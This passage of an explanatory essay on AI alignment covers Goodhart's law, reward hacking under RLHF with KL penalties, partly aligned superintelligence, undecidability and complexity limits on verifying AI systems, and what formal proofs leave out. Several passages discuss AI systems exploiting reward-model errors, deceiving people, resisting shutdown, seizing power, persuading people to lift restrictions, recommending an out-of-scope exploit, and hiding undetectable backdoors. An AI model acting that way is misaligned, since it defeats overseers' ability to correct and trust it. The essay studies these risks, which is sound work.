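A proxy may also be right on average and badly wrong in rare cases. Someone who picks options at random will seldom hit those cases, but a system that searches for the highest score will tend to find them. Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether the law holds depends on how common very large errors are.

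In the model, the proxy is the true goal plus an error, and optimisation means keeping only the options that score in some top fraction on the proxy. Most of the results assume that the error is independent of the goal. If both follow normal distributions, very large errors are so rare that a high proxy score still indicates a good option. For example, if the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, about 80% of a very high score comes from the true goal. If the error follows a power law, which makes huge values far more common, and the goal has an upper limit, stricter selection first improves the goal and then makes it worse. With extremely strict selection, nearly every remaining option scores highly because of a huge error, and the options are on average no better than with no selection.

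For heavy-tailed errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, the limit is the top 49%. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Selection can be very harmful if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but very large errors are most likely for the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal goes to minus infinity.

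They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. The resulting proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one that scores best on the proxy scores only 986 on the true goal, while the best version scores 56,539. The designers left nothing out of the proxy and got only one number wrong. But the simulation's scores are enormous for matching a user's taste almost exactly and very small for coming close, so it is unusually sensitive to small mistakes.

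*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies more cases where the error and the goal are related. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting on the proxy still improves the goal without limit. The paper calls this "benign", even though the correlation between the proxy and the goal falls to zero among the top options. In one example with heavy-tailed errors, the largest errors occur with the lowest values of the goal, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum.

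*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the same idea to chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. To stop the chatbot from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they usually penalise it for departing from the original model. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the chatbot often gives answers that the original would almost never give. For scale, a chatbot that gave only answers from the half of the original's that the reward model rated higher would have a divergence of 0.69.

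Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty offers no protection if the reward has heavy tails. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t². Rewards above a million occur once in a trillion answers. If training makes the chatbot give such answers once in 10,000, its average reward rises by at least about 100, but its divergence from the original model is less than 0.002. The other 9,999 answers are the same as before, so if the huge rewards come from errors in the reward model, users are no better off. If the probability of a reward above t were instead e⁻ᵗ, which falls much faster, the same change would produce a divergence of about 100, and the penalty would prevent it.

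Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit when the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. They tested two publicly available reward models on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 generated by a chatbot. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for strings with extreme scores found nothing that would get round the penalty. This is modestly reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues point out that they searched only a tiny fraction of possible strings and that real errors are probably not independent of quality. They also describe an unbiased, light-tailed error that affects only middling answers. Strict selection then picks middling answers, because only their scores can be raised by error.

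All of these theorems describe what happens as optimisation becomes arbitrarily strong. How strong it must be before harm begins varies enormously. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider errors whose typical size is 1/256 that of the variation in the goal. If the errors follow a power law and the goal has an upper limit, harm begins when selection narrows to about the best one in 256. In their example where the goal also follows a power law, harm begins only at about one in four million. Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies with high rewards exist, not that training will find them. The results therefore don't show that today's training is ruinous, but they do undermine the assumption that a proxy that works well now will keep working as systems get better at maximising it.

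### Partly aligned superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think an AI system's values have to be perfect. In their book's online supplement, under the heading *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they say that people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI system with some tolerance for error and still get an excellent future. But they don't think a partly aligned superintelligence would produce a partly good outcome. A system might behave well 95% of the time today for many reasons, and few of those reasons would lead it to treat people well once it could reshape the world.

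In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that picking up some humanlike values is different from having all human values with a low weight. Even a tiny weight on human welfare might leave people a lot. In the two-good example, a system that gives y a weight of one in a thousand still leaves it a tenth of a unit, and a thousandth of the universe's resources would be an enormous amount. But a system might care about "free people getting what they want" in a way that no human would recognise. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for that. It might hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would also interfere, much as people who want to preserve nature might still edit out its most agonising parasites.

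This argument depends on the system's concepts being wrong and on nobody being able to correct it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers don't have to list every human value with the right weight, because developers could in principle build a system that does what people mean, but they think current training methods are far too crude to produce one. They also say it matters more in practice that the system lets people modify it when they notice a mistake, and they expect this to be hard to preserve as systems become more capable.

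In a 2025 essay on their book, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world. But he denies that developers need to build systems with goals that anyone would want optimised that hard. He wants systems that follow instructions without deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power. Perfect long-term goals would not guarantee this, because a system might take over the world to achieve them.

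Carlsmith argues that safety depends mostly on how a system judges its own actions. A person who refuses to lie checks whether what they are about to say is a lie, rather than trying to minimise the total number of lies in the world. Similarly, a system could refuse to seize power because of what that action is, even if it had odd views about what makes a good future. Its reasons could be quite alien, as long as they led it to refuse in the situations it actually met. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

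A system with some desire for power also won't necessarily act on it. The desire has to outweigh its aversion to failing and to the actions needed to gain power, and developers can make failure more likely by restricting its options. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky and Soares in effect assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the system, so that any desire for power would be enough to make it try.

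Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter. People will want some systems to pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years, and a rule against certain actions then becomes an obstacle to the goal. The system may find an equally harmful route that the rule does not cover. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down chances to gain power. The break-in at Hugging Face supports his caution, since an agent recommended the exploit even though it had the concept needed to classify the exploit as out of scope.

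### A dam that has to keep rising

AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong describes the usual view of the problem by comparing alignment to a dam. As an AI system becomes more capable, the water behind the dam rises, and it will get through any crack or over the top. On this view, a method that works in one setting will fail in another where the system is capable enough to get round it, so only a nearly perfect method is useful. Combining imperfect methods does not help much, because the benefit depends on their failing independently, and a capable system may defeat them together. For example, a system that has an incomplete goal and can communicate with people only through text may be clever enough to exploit the gap in the goal and persuade someone to lift the restriction.

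Armstrong contrasts this with concept extrapolation, which aims to keep a system aligned through each change in its surroundings or abilities instead of finding one method that works forever. Imperfect methods can be useful here, because a method that handles one change may also handle a much later one, and two methods that would each fail alone may succeed together. Armstrong is only describing how the two approaches differ, and does not argue that concept extrapolation will succeed. Concept extrapolation also leaves open how a system could preserve its aims as it changes itself.

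Two researchers debated much the same question in an online exchange on "good-enough" alignment. One worried about an AI system a little more intelligent than the cleverest person, with slightly wrong values. The other asked why the most powerful people in history, many of whom had values that now seem horrifying, had not put humanity's existence at risk. The first answered that those people lived in less dangerous times and that none of them grew up inside an AGI laboratory.

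The second researcher mainly objected that this worry assumes developers have already failed. Developers can inspect a system's reasoning, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to help them understand later ones. Any bad optimisation they still missed would probably have little effect, because otherwise they would have caught it. The first researcher replied that people who are serious about safety do not accept "it's probably fine", and should ask for an estimate of the probability. The second agreed that the phrase alone was not enough evidence.

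They ended up disagreeing mainly about scale. Developers might have tools they trust for a system with, say, five times human intelligence, but they would also need to know that the system was no more capable than that. The first researcher doubted that they could know this. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could imitate many different people, so its performance when imitating any one of them understated its abilities. The second researcher thought that developers could find techniques that keep working as computing power and data grow by several orders of magnitude. Such techniques would give developers time to notice and correct slightly wrong values, whereas others might stop working before anyone realised how capable the system had become.

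## Can any general method decide whether a system is aligned?

Even if developers had an exact specification of what they wanted from an AI system, they would still have to find out whether a given system met it. Mathematical results from 1936 and 1953 show that no program can do this correctly for every possible system by examining its code. Several recent papers make the much stronger claim that nobody can prove an advanced AI system aligned.

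### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

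No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually halts. To see why, suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes any program's code, uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own code, and does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct. A yes-or-no question like this one, which no single algorithm can answer correctly in every case, is called undecidable.

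Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Every such property is undecidable. "Its outputs always meet the specification" is normally a property of this kind. The theorem does not cover facts about the code itself, such as its length, or questions with a time limit, such as whether a program halts within a million steps. Anyone can answer those by counting or by running the program.

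*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the argument that applies directly to AI. It describes a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on its own code. The model misbehaves if the verifier certifies it and behaves well if the verifier rejects it, so the verifier is wrong either way. Wrongly rejecting the model is the less serious error, because it only turns away a harmless system.

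### A program that does harm only if another one halts

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply the halting problem to harm. They look for a function Harm(R, D) that takes a program R and an input D, possibly the state of the whole world, and answers whether running R on D will harm humans. They grant for the sake of argument that programmers can state precisely what they want to prevent. To show that no such function exists, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I and works in two steps:

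1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this step cannot hurt anyone.
2. If T finishes, it runs a routine that harms humans.

HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with a Harm function that worked for every program could solve the halting problem by checking whether HaltHarm does harm when given T and I. Since nobody can solve the halting problem, no Harm function works for every program.

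This result does not stop people from judging particular programs. Suppose T searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stops if it finds any. For centuries nobody knew whether such numbers exist, and so whether HaltHarm is safe to run with this T. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that none exist (Fermat's last theorem), so the search never ends and the harm never happens.

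Alfonseca and colleagues point out that such questions can be very hard even for tiny programs. When they wrote, people believed that about 40 machines with only five working states would run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of these cases. Still, no method works for machines of every size.

Undecidability does mean that, for any proof system that proves only truths and whose proofs a computer can check, there is a harmless program that the system cannot prove harmless. If the system could prove of every non-halting program that it never halts, people could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof that it never halts turned up. Since the halting problem is undecidable, at least one program must run forever without the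 system being able to prove it. HaltHarm is harmless when given that program, and the system cannot prove that either. A stronger proof system might be able to. More importantly, this gives no reason to think that an AI system would be one of the unprovable cases if its designers had built it with a proof in mind.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling. But they think it is useless for a superintelligence, because one would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and take the state of the world as its input. Programmers already write sorting routines in Turing-complete languages and prove that they sort, so the language alone does not prevent verification. The breadth of the input is a better objection. A designer who restricts a system enough to verify it may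 also remove the abilities that would make it useful against epidemics or climate change.

They also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and could take some action that harms humans. If such a machine simply ran every program it received, no method could predict for every input whether it would do harm. But people would still judge the machine unsafe, because some inputs obviously lead to harm. A different machine might run every program inside a sealed environment, where no program could trigger the harmful action. That machine could also carry out any computation, and proving it safe would only require showing that the seal holds.

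The paper also defines containment strictly. A control strategy must stop the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A guard that blocked every action it could not confirm was safe within an hour would fail this definition because it would block some harmless actions, even if it never let a harmful one through. Yampolskiy, who usually argues strongly for impossibility results, remarks in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

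### Which errors a verifier can avoid

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, and complete if it certifies every aligned one. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three. Exhaustive checking of a finite network can be sound and complete but very slow. Some fast tools are sound but cover only a limited region of inputs. A benchmark can be quick to run and pass every aligned system, but also pass some misaligned ones.

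Of the three, completeness is the easiest to give up, because developers do not need a verifier that recognises every aligned system. If it rejected 999 out of 1,000 aligned designs, they could still deploy the one it certified, provided it was useful.

Agarwal bases the three-way conflict on two theorems. The computational theorem combines Rice's theorem with results on the difficulty of verifying neural networks to show that no sound and complete verifier is tractable. Agarwal concedes that today's language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they have fixed context windows (limits on how much text they can take in at once) and finite numerical precision. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to them, so for these models the argument relies on the difficulty of verifying finite networks.

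The statistical theorem is supposed to show that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. Agarwal reasons that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and that some misaligned system will give the same answers as an aligned one on all of them. In the paper's main example, a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than the system's threshold, θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries no input in that gap cannot tell them apart.

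But a verifier that knew the specification would try 0.05, and that one test would distinguish the two systems. It might not even need to run a test. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, so it could read θ from the code and compare it with 0.05. The statistical theorem holds for testers who see only a system's outputs, but people who prove things about programs normally read the code.

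The three-way conflict still holds despite this objection because it already follows from the computational theorem. But Agarwal's further claim that the statistical barrier would remain even if somebody found a fast way to verify networks is wrong for a verifier that can read the code.

Agarwal also tested a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which was meant to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. Agarwal checked it with interval bound propagation, which computes a range of possible values for each unit from the ranges of the units that feed into it. The method certified a region covering 49% of the square but failed on regions of 64% or more. This result mostly reflects the roughness of the method, though Agarwal treats it as confirmation of the general limit. A network of this size divides the square into at most 529 pieces and is linear on each,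 so a slower method could have settled the question exactly. The network also scored only 95% on a grid of test points, so it may not have met the requirement everywhere. If it didn't, the method was right not to certify it.

### Two conclusions that do not follow

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) tries to show that no verifier can certify all safe behaviour, even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly requires a program about as long as the record itself.

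Hasan encodes a single interaction (the AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow) as a string x. The main theorem is that, for large enough n, a given sound proof system cannot prove that any particular x both complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n. If it could, a short program could search through the proof system's proofs until it found one of this kind, and then print x. This program would need only a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes about log n bits. So x would have a description far shorter than n, and its complexity could not be greater than n.

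Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This does not follow, because a proof system that cannot prove that x is complex may still be able to prove that x complies. For example, if the policy is that a car must choose a speed below 30 miles per hour, a verifier can confirm compliance by reading one number, however complex the camera images recorded along with it. Hasan also recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, which makes sense only if compliance is provable.

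Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim to prove that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable, and propose using several competing agents instead. In a supplement, they construct an agent that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The agent's outputs settle to a constant value if the machine halts and keep changing if it doesn't. A method that could tell for every agent whether its outputs settle would therefore solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable, so no such method exists.

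The argument is correct up to this point, but the supplement then extends the conclusion from the special agent to "any LLM AI agent". This is like arguing that because the halting problem is undecidable, nobody can tell whether a program that prints "hello" and stops will halt. A language-model agent that always gives the same reply does settle down. Settling down also isn't the same as being aligned, since an agent might settle on a harmful answer or vary for ever among harmless ones. And an agent can be aligned even if nobody can tell whether it is, so the proof doesn't show that perfect alignment is unattainable.

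### Building from parts that people have already verified

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can judge every AI system, but they argue that people can still build one that is provably aligned. They propose that developers start with a finite set of components proved to be aligned and a finite set of ways to combine them that are proved to preserve alignment. Every system built this way would be aligned, and infinitely many such systems would be possible.

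The hard part is finding combinations that preserve the property. A layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of layers. But if developers put the network in a loop, as they do when they turn a language model into an agent, the result may never halt. Melo and colleagues would therefore force every system to stop, for example with a counter that puts it into a final state after a set number of steps.

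If a system always halts, developers could in principle check its output for every input of a fixed length, but there are 2ᴸ inputs of L bits, so this is usually infeasible. Halting also makes a filter possible. A judging program checks each answer before anyone acts on it. If it rejects an answer, the system instead gives a fallback answer that the judging program is known to accept. The whole system then satisfies the judging program on every input, whatever the network inside it does.

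This guarantee is only as good as the judging program, which takes the place of the specification. Melo and colleagues say that defining this program is the main practical difficulty. The program would also need a world model to judge whether an answer will lead to harm. And a filter that checks answers one at a time may miss harm that several answers cause together, such as two answers that each contain half the instructions for making a poison. Großmann notes that, similarly, individually aligned AI systems can form a harmful collective.

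### One finite machine or all of them?

The halting problem is decidable for a computer with finite memory, even without a step counter. A computer with M bits of memory and no further input can be in at most 2ᴹ different states. If it runs for more than 2ᴹ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. We could in principle find out whether it halts by running it for that long, but this can take far too much time, since even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

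Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* includes a reply to Melo and colleagues. The paper takes the word "unverifiability" from Yampolskiy, who used it broadly and informally in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. Gumbau Mezquita gives it a technical meaning that covers both undecidable questions and intractable ones, which are answerable in principle but require computation that grows too fast to be practical in the worst case.

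Gumbau Mezquita agrees that people can decide whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. (First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists", applied to individual objects.) The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a statement that describes a complete run ending in a halt, laid out on a finite grid of times and memory cells. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if the machine halts.

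A designer with one system in one data centre doesn't need such an algorithm, because they only need a guarantee about that system on that hardware. If they later move it to a larger data centre, they can verify it again. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a guarantee across all finite hardware is necessary because a system that modifies itself could turn into any configuration, but verifying a self-modifying system is a different problem from verifying a fixed one.

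Designers may be able to get a guarantee even for hardware of every size. A proof that a sorting routine works, for example, covers lists of every finite length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single method for deciding all statements about finite structures, but it does not rule out proving a particular statement.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that verifying one finite system can be intractable, and so reaches the same conflict between soundness, completeness and tractability as Agarwal without relying on sampling. The argument depends on an unproved claim that specifying alignment requires a logic expressive enough to describe unlimited recursion. A short list of prohibitions might need a much less expressive logic. The stated result is also slightly too strong, because the standard assumption it relies on, P ≠ PSPACE, would rule out polynomial-time methods but not every method faster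 than exponential.

A more basic slip is the paper's claim that first-order logic is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, but logicians normally formulate Peano arithmetic in first-order logic. First-order logic cannot single out the whole numbers, though, because any first-order theory that is true of them is also true of other, "non-standard" structures.

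None of the main results depends on this slip. Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the result about finite systems don't involve Peano arithmetic. Gumbau Mezquita also relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which does, but it applies to the ordinary first-order version. It states that any consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. No single theory of this kind can therefore prove every true statement about the safety of AI systems, but the theorem doesn't identify any particular system whose safety is unprovable.

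### What it costs to verify a finite system

For finite systems, then, the main obstacle is the time and memory that verification takes. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes according to how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Großmann and Wurm (2026) report or prove results that place several verification questions in such classes. The table lists these questions roughly in order of difficulty.

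| Class | What it means | A question that is complete for it |
|---|---|---|
| NP | A "yes" is quick to check once somebody supplies the right example | Can some permitted input make a simple network break a rule? |
| coNP | A "no" is quick to check once somebody supplies a counterexample | Does the network obey the rule on every permitted input? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | A "yes" needs one example that works against every possible challenge | Is there a trigger that changes the network's answer on every input? |
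| PSPACE | Memory grows polynomially, but time may grow exponentially | Does a finite machine always obey a given rule about the order of events? |
| EXPSPACE | Memory may grow exponentially | Does a certain kind of transformer accept any input at all, of any length? |

Guy Katz and colleagues proved the NP result in 2017 for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly check whether it breaks a linear rule. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Many of these are impossible in any given network, and practical tools save time by ruling out large groups of them at once. Unless P = NP, however, no tool can check every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

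Jasper Yao proves a similar coNP result in *The Alignment Trap*, using logical formulas. Given a formula with 100 true-or-false variables, one can build a system that receives values for the variables, acts safely if they make the formula true, and does harm if they make it false. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values. A fast verifier for perfect safety could therefore also quickly recognise formulas that are always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

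Yao claims that verification stays this hard even if people accept a small failure probability per input. But the theorem requires this probability to be smaller than the system's lowest possible non-zero failure rate. If all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs are equally likely, a system that fails on just one of them has a failure rate of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A system with a lower failure rate never fails, so the theorem still covers only perfect safety.

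By Yao's own formula, the upper edge of the hard region falls exponentially as systems grow more complex. In the example with formulas, a requirement of one failure in a billion is outside the region once there are 30 variables. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to people who would accept that failure rate. The formula also contradicts Yao's claim that this requirement falls inside the hard region for any sufficiently complex system.

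The hardest problem in the table concerns transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text instead of averaging over many. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete. Unlike the NP and coNP results, this rules out a polynomial-time method without relying on an unproved assumption.

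The proof works because a small transformer can check that a very long input counts upwards correctly. For any number n, it is possible to build a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10 that is 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, so a verifier may have to reason about inputs too long to write down.

Such an input would not fit in a real language model's context window either. If inputs can be no longer than the size of the model, the question is in NP, since anyone can check a proposed input by running the transformer on it. NP-complete problems can still take a great deal of computation to solve, and an agent that stores notes outside its context window can work with more text than the window holds. But Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their hardness proof needs transformers that can encode large counters,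 and suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These results describe the hardest cases. If a problem is coNP-complete, any method will be slow on some cases (assuming P ≠ NP) but may be fast on many others. As Wurm notes, even a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem may have easy instances. A developer can look for designs that are easy to verify, rather than having to verify whatever network an opponent chooses.

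Yao argues that the worst case is still the right one to consider for advanced AI. A capable system searches for unusual situations that serve its goals, may behave well only while people are testing it, and could do irreversible harm by failing once. These are good reasons to want a guarantee that covers every input the system might meet. But the "worst case" in a complexity result is the network that is hardest to verify, not the input on which a network behaves worst. A network can be easy to verify on all its inputs. In an extreme example, a network with all its weights set to zero gives the same output for every input.

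Yao's position is stronger if someone wants the network to be hard to verify. Wurm describes a result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues about backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make a network misbehave when it receives a particular trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. A company that buys a network from an untrusted supplier therefore cannot assume that the network is easy to verify. A developer who controls the whole training process is better placed, although training may also produce hard-to-verify networks by accident.

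Adding a little noise to a network's weights does not always make hard cases easy to verify. Mojtaba Soltanalian, whose work Wurm also describes, shows that even after a small random amount is added to every weight, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly. Wurm considers changes to the weights caused by faults, such as those in a memory chip, and asks whether any combination of small faults could make a network unsafe. Answering this is even harder in general than verifying the original network. A proof that covers a network exactly as its developers stored it may therefore take much less computation than one that also covers damage to the hardware.

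Developers can avoid much of the computation by accepting a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". Interval bound propagation is fast because it treats each unit separately, but this also makes it imprecise. Suppose two units both pass on the same input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method uses only the range of each unit's value, so it places the result between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x into 100 pieces narrows this to between −0.01 and 0.01. With ten inputs, splitting each range this way would give 10²⁰ combinations to check. Better tools choose where to split and track some of the connections between units, so they often need far fewer pieces.

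### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The size of the networks that verifiers can handle in 2026 depends partly on the question being asked. In 2017 Katz and colleagues checked networks with 300 ReLU units that gave advice on avoiding collisions between aircraft. Newer tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can check some image classifiers with millions of parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training), but the questions are narrow, typically whether any tiny change to the pixels of one photograph would change its label. A proof that no such change would alter the label covers an enormous number of nearly identical images.

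Agarwal considers sound and complete verification practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers and safety-critical classifiers that receive a limited range of inputs. Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe substantial progress on feed-forward networks, in which information passes straight from input to output, but write that transformers "remain largely out of reach".

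A developer could verify a small controller that limits what a larger AI system can do, but today's tools cannot prove that a leading language model would never produce a forbidden output on any input that fits in its context window.

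## What can a proof say about failures nobody foresaw?

Even if developers could effortlessly get a proof for any system that met its specification, they would still have to worry about unforeseen failures, meaning kinds of failure that nobody had put into the specification, the world model or the tests.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a false alarm during the Cold War. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe it, because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth, which the system's designers had not anticipated.

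Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, concluded that proving the system correct would not have prevented the false alarm. A program works with a model that keeps a few details of the world and ignores the rest. Some traffic lights, for example, detect waiting vehicles by their metal, so a cyclist may wait a long time because a bicycle contains too little of it. Verification compares a program with a specification written in terms of the same model. It does not check whether the model fits the world, and Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how to do that. The warning system's model did not include the moon, so its designers could have proved the program correct without noticing the problem.

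### Meeting the specification and missing the point

A proof also leaves open whether the specification describes what people want. Smith imagines a program for factoring a number C, whose specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then tries 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer adds a rule that neither answer may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both proofs are sound. Smith thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because the proofs show only that two formal descriptions agree.

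Longer specifications have the same problem. Smith imagines a buyer who orders refrigerators from a supplier and specifies the temperature, power consumption, cost and volume. A cold plastic bag might meet the specification, and so might a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door. The buyer would also have to describe proper use, or a customer could put a running toaster inside and complain about the temperature. Contracts between people work because both sides fill such gaps with common sense, which Smith said computers lacked. Today's language models have a good deal of it and would probably recognize that the plastic bag isn't what the buyer wants. But a verifier can't use this knowledge until someone has turned it into formal statements, which may also leave something out.

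Running the system in a simulation does not solve the problem either. Smith points out that programmers build a simulation from a model, so it tests the program against that model without checking whether the model matches the world. A simulated attack on Thule would have included a moonrise only if somebody had already thought to include one.

### Fetzer's objection

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause physical machines to do things. On this view, no method of guaranteeing a program's performance can be completely reliable, even in theory.

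In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) denied that anyone in their field had promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised just that when he wrote that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, saying that he objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

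The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter, later made much the same point as Smith. She wrote in a column, quoted by the computing history blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute later in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, which compares verification to the rest of applied mathematics. Engineers prove theorems about a model of a thing, and the conclusions hold for the thing itself if the model fits closely enough. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but experience can give people good reason to think it does. Barwise considers the models of computers better than most, because people understand the machines they have built.

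This advantage shrinks when the proof is about what an AI agent's e-mails will lead people to do, because people aren't made to match a design as chips are. Manufacturers also reject chips that don't match their design.

Barwise also reports a more modest defence by John Dobson and Brian Randell, who held that a proof of correctness shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible. That can still be very valuable. If somebody has proved that a program never reads or writes outside its own memory, then no input can make it do so, even one that no attacker has thought of yet, as long as the compiler and the hardware work as assumed. Paulson (2025) says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. But testing can't replace verification either, because a short drive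 tells a motorist a lot about how a car will handle elsewhere, while software that passes its tests can still fail catastrophically under one rare and very specific condition.

### Where verified software goes wrong

Engineers have since verified programs large enough to show where failures still occur. Some of these are distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes, which is notoriously hard to program correctly. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16.

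| Where the bug was | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
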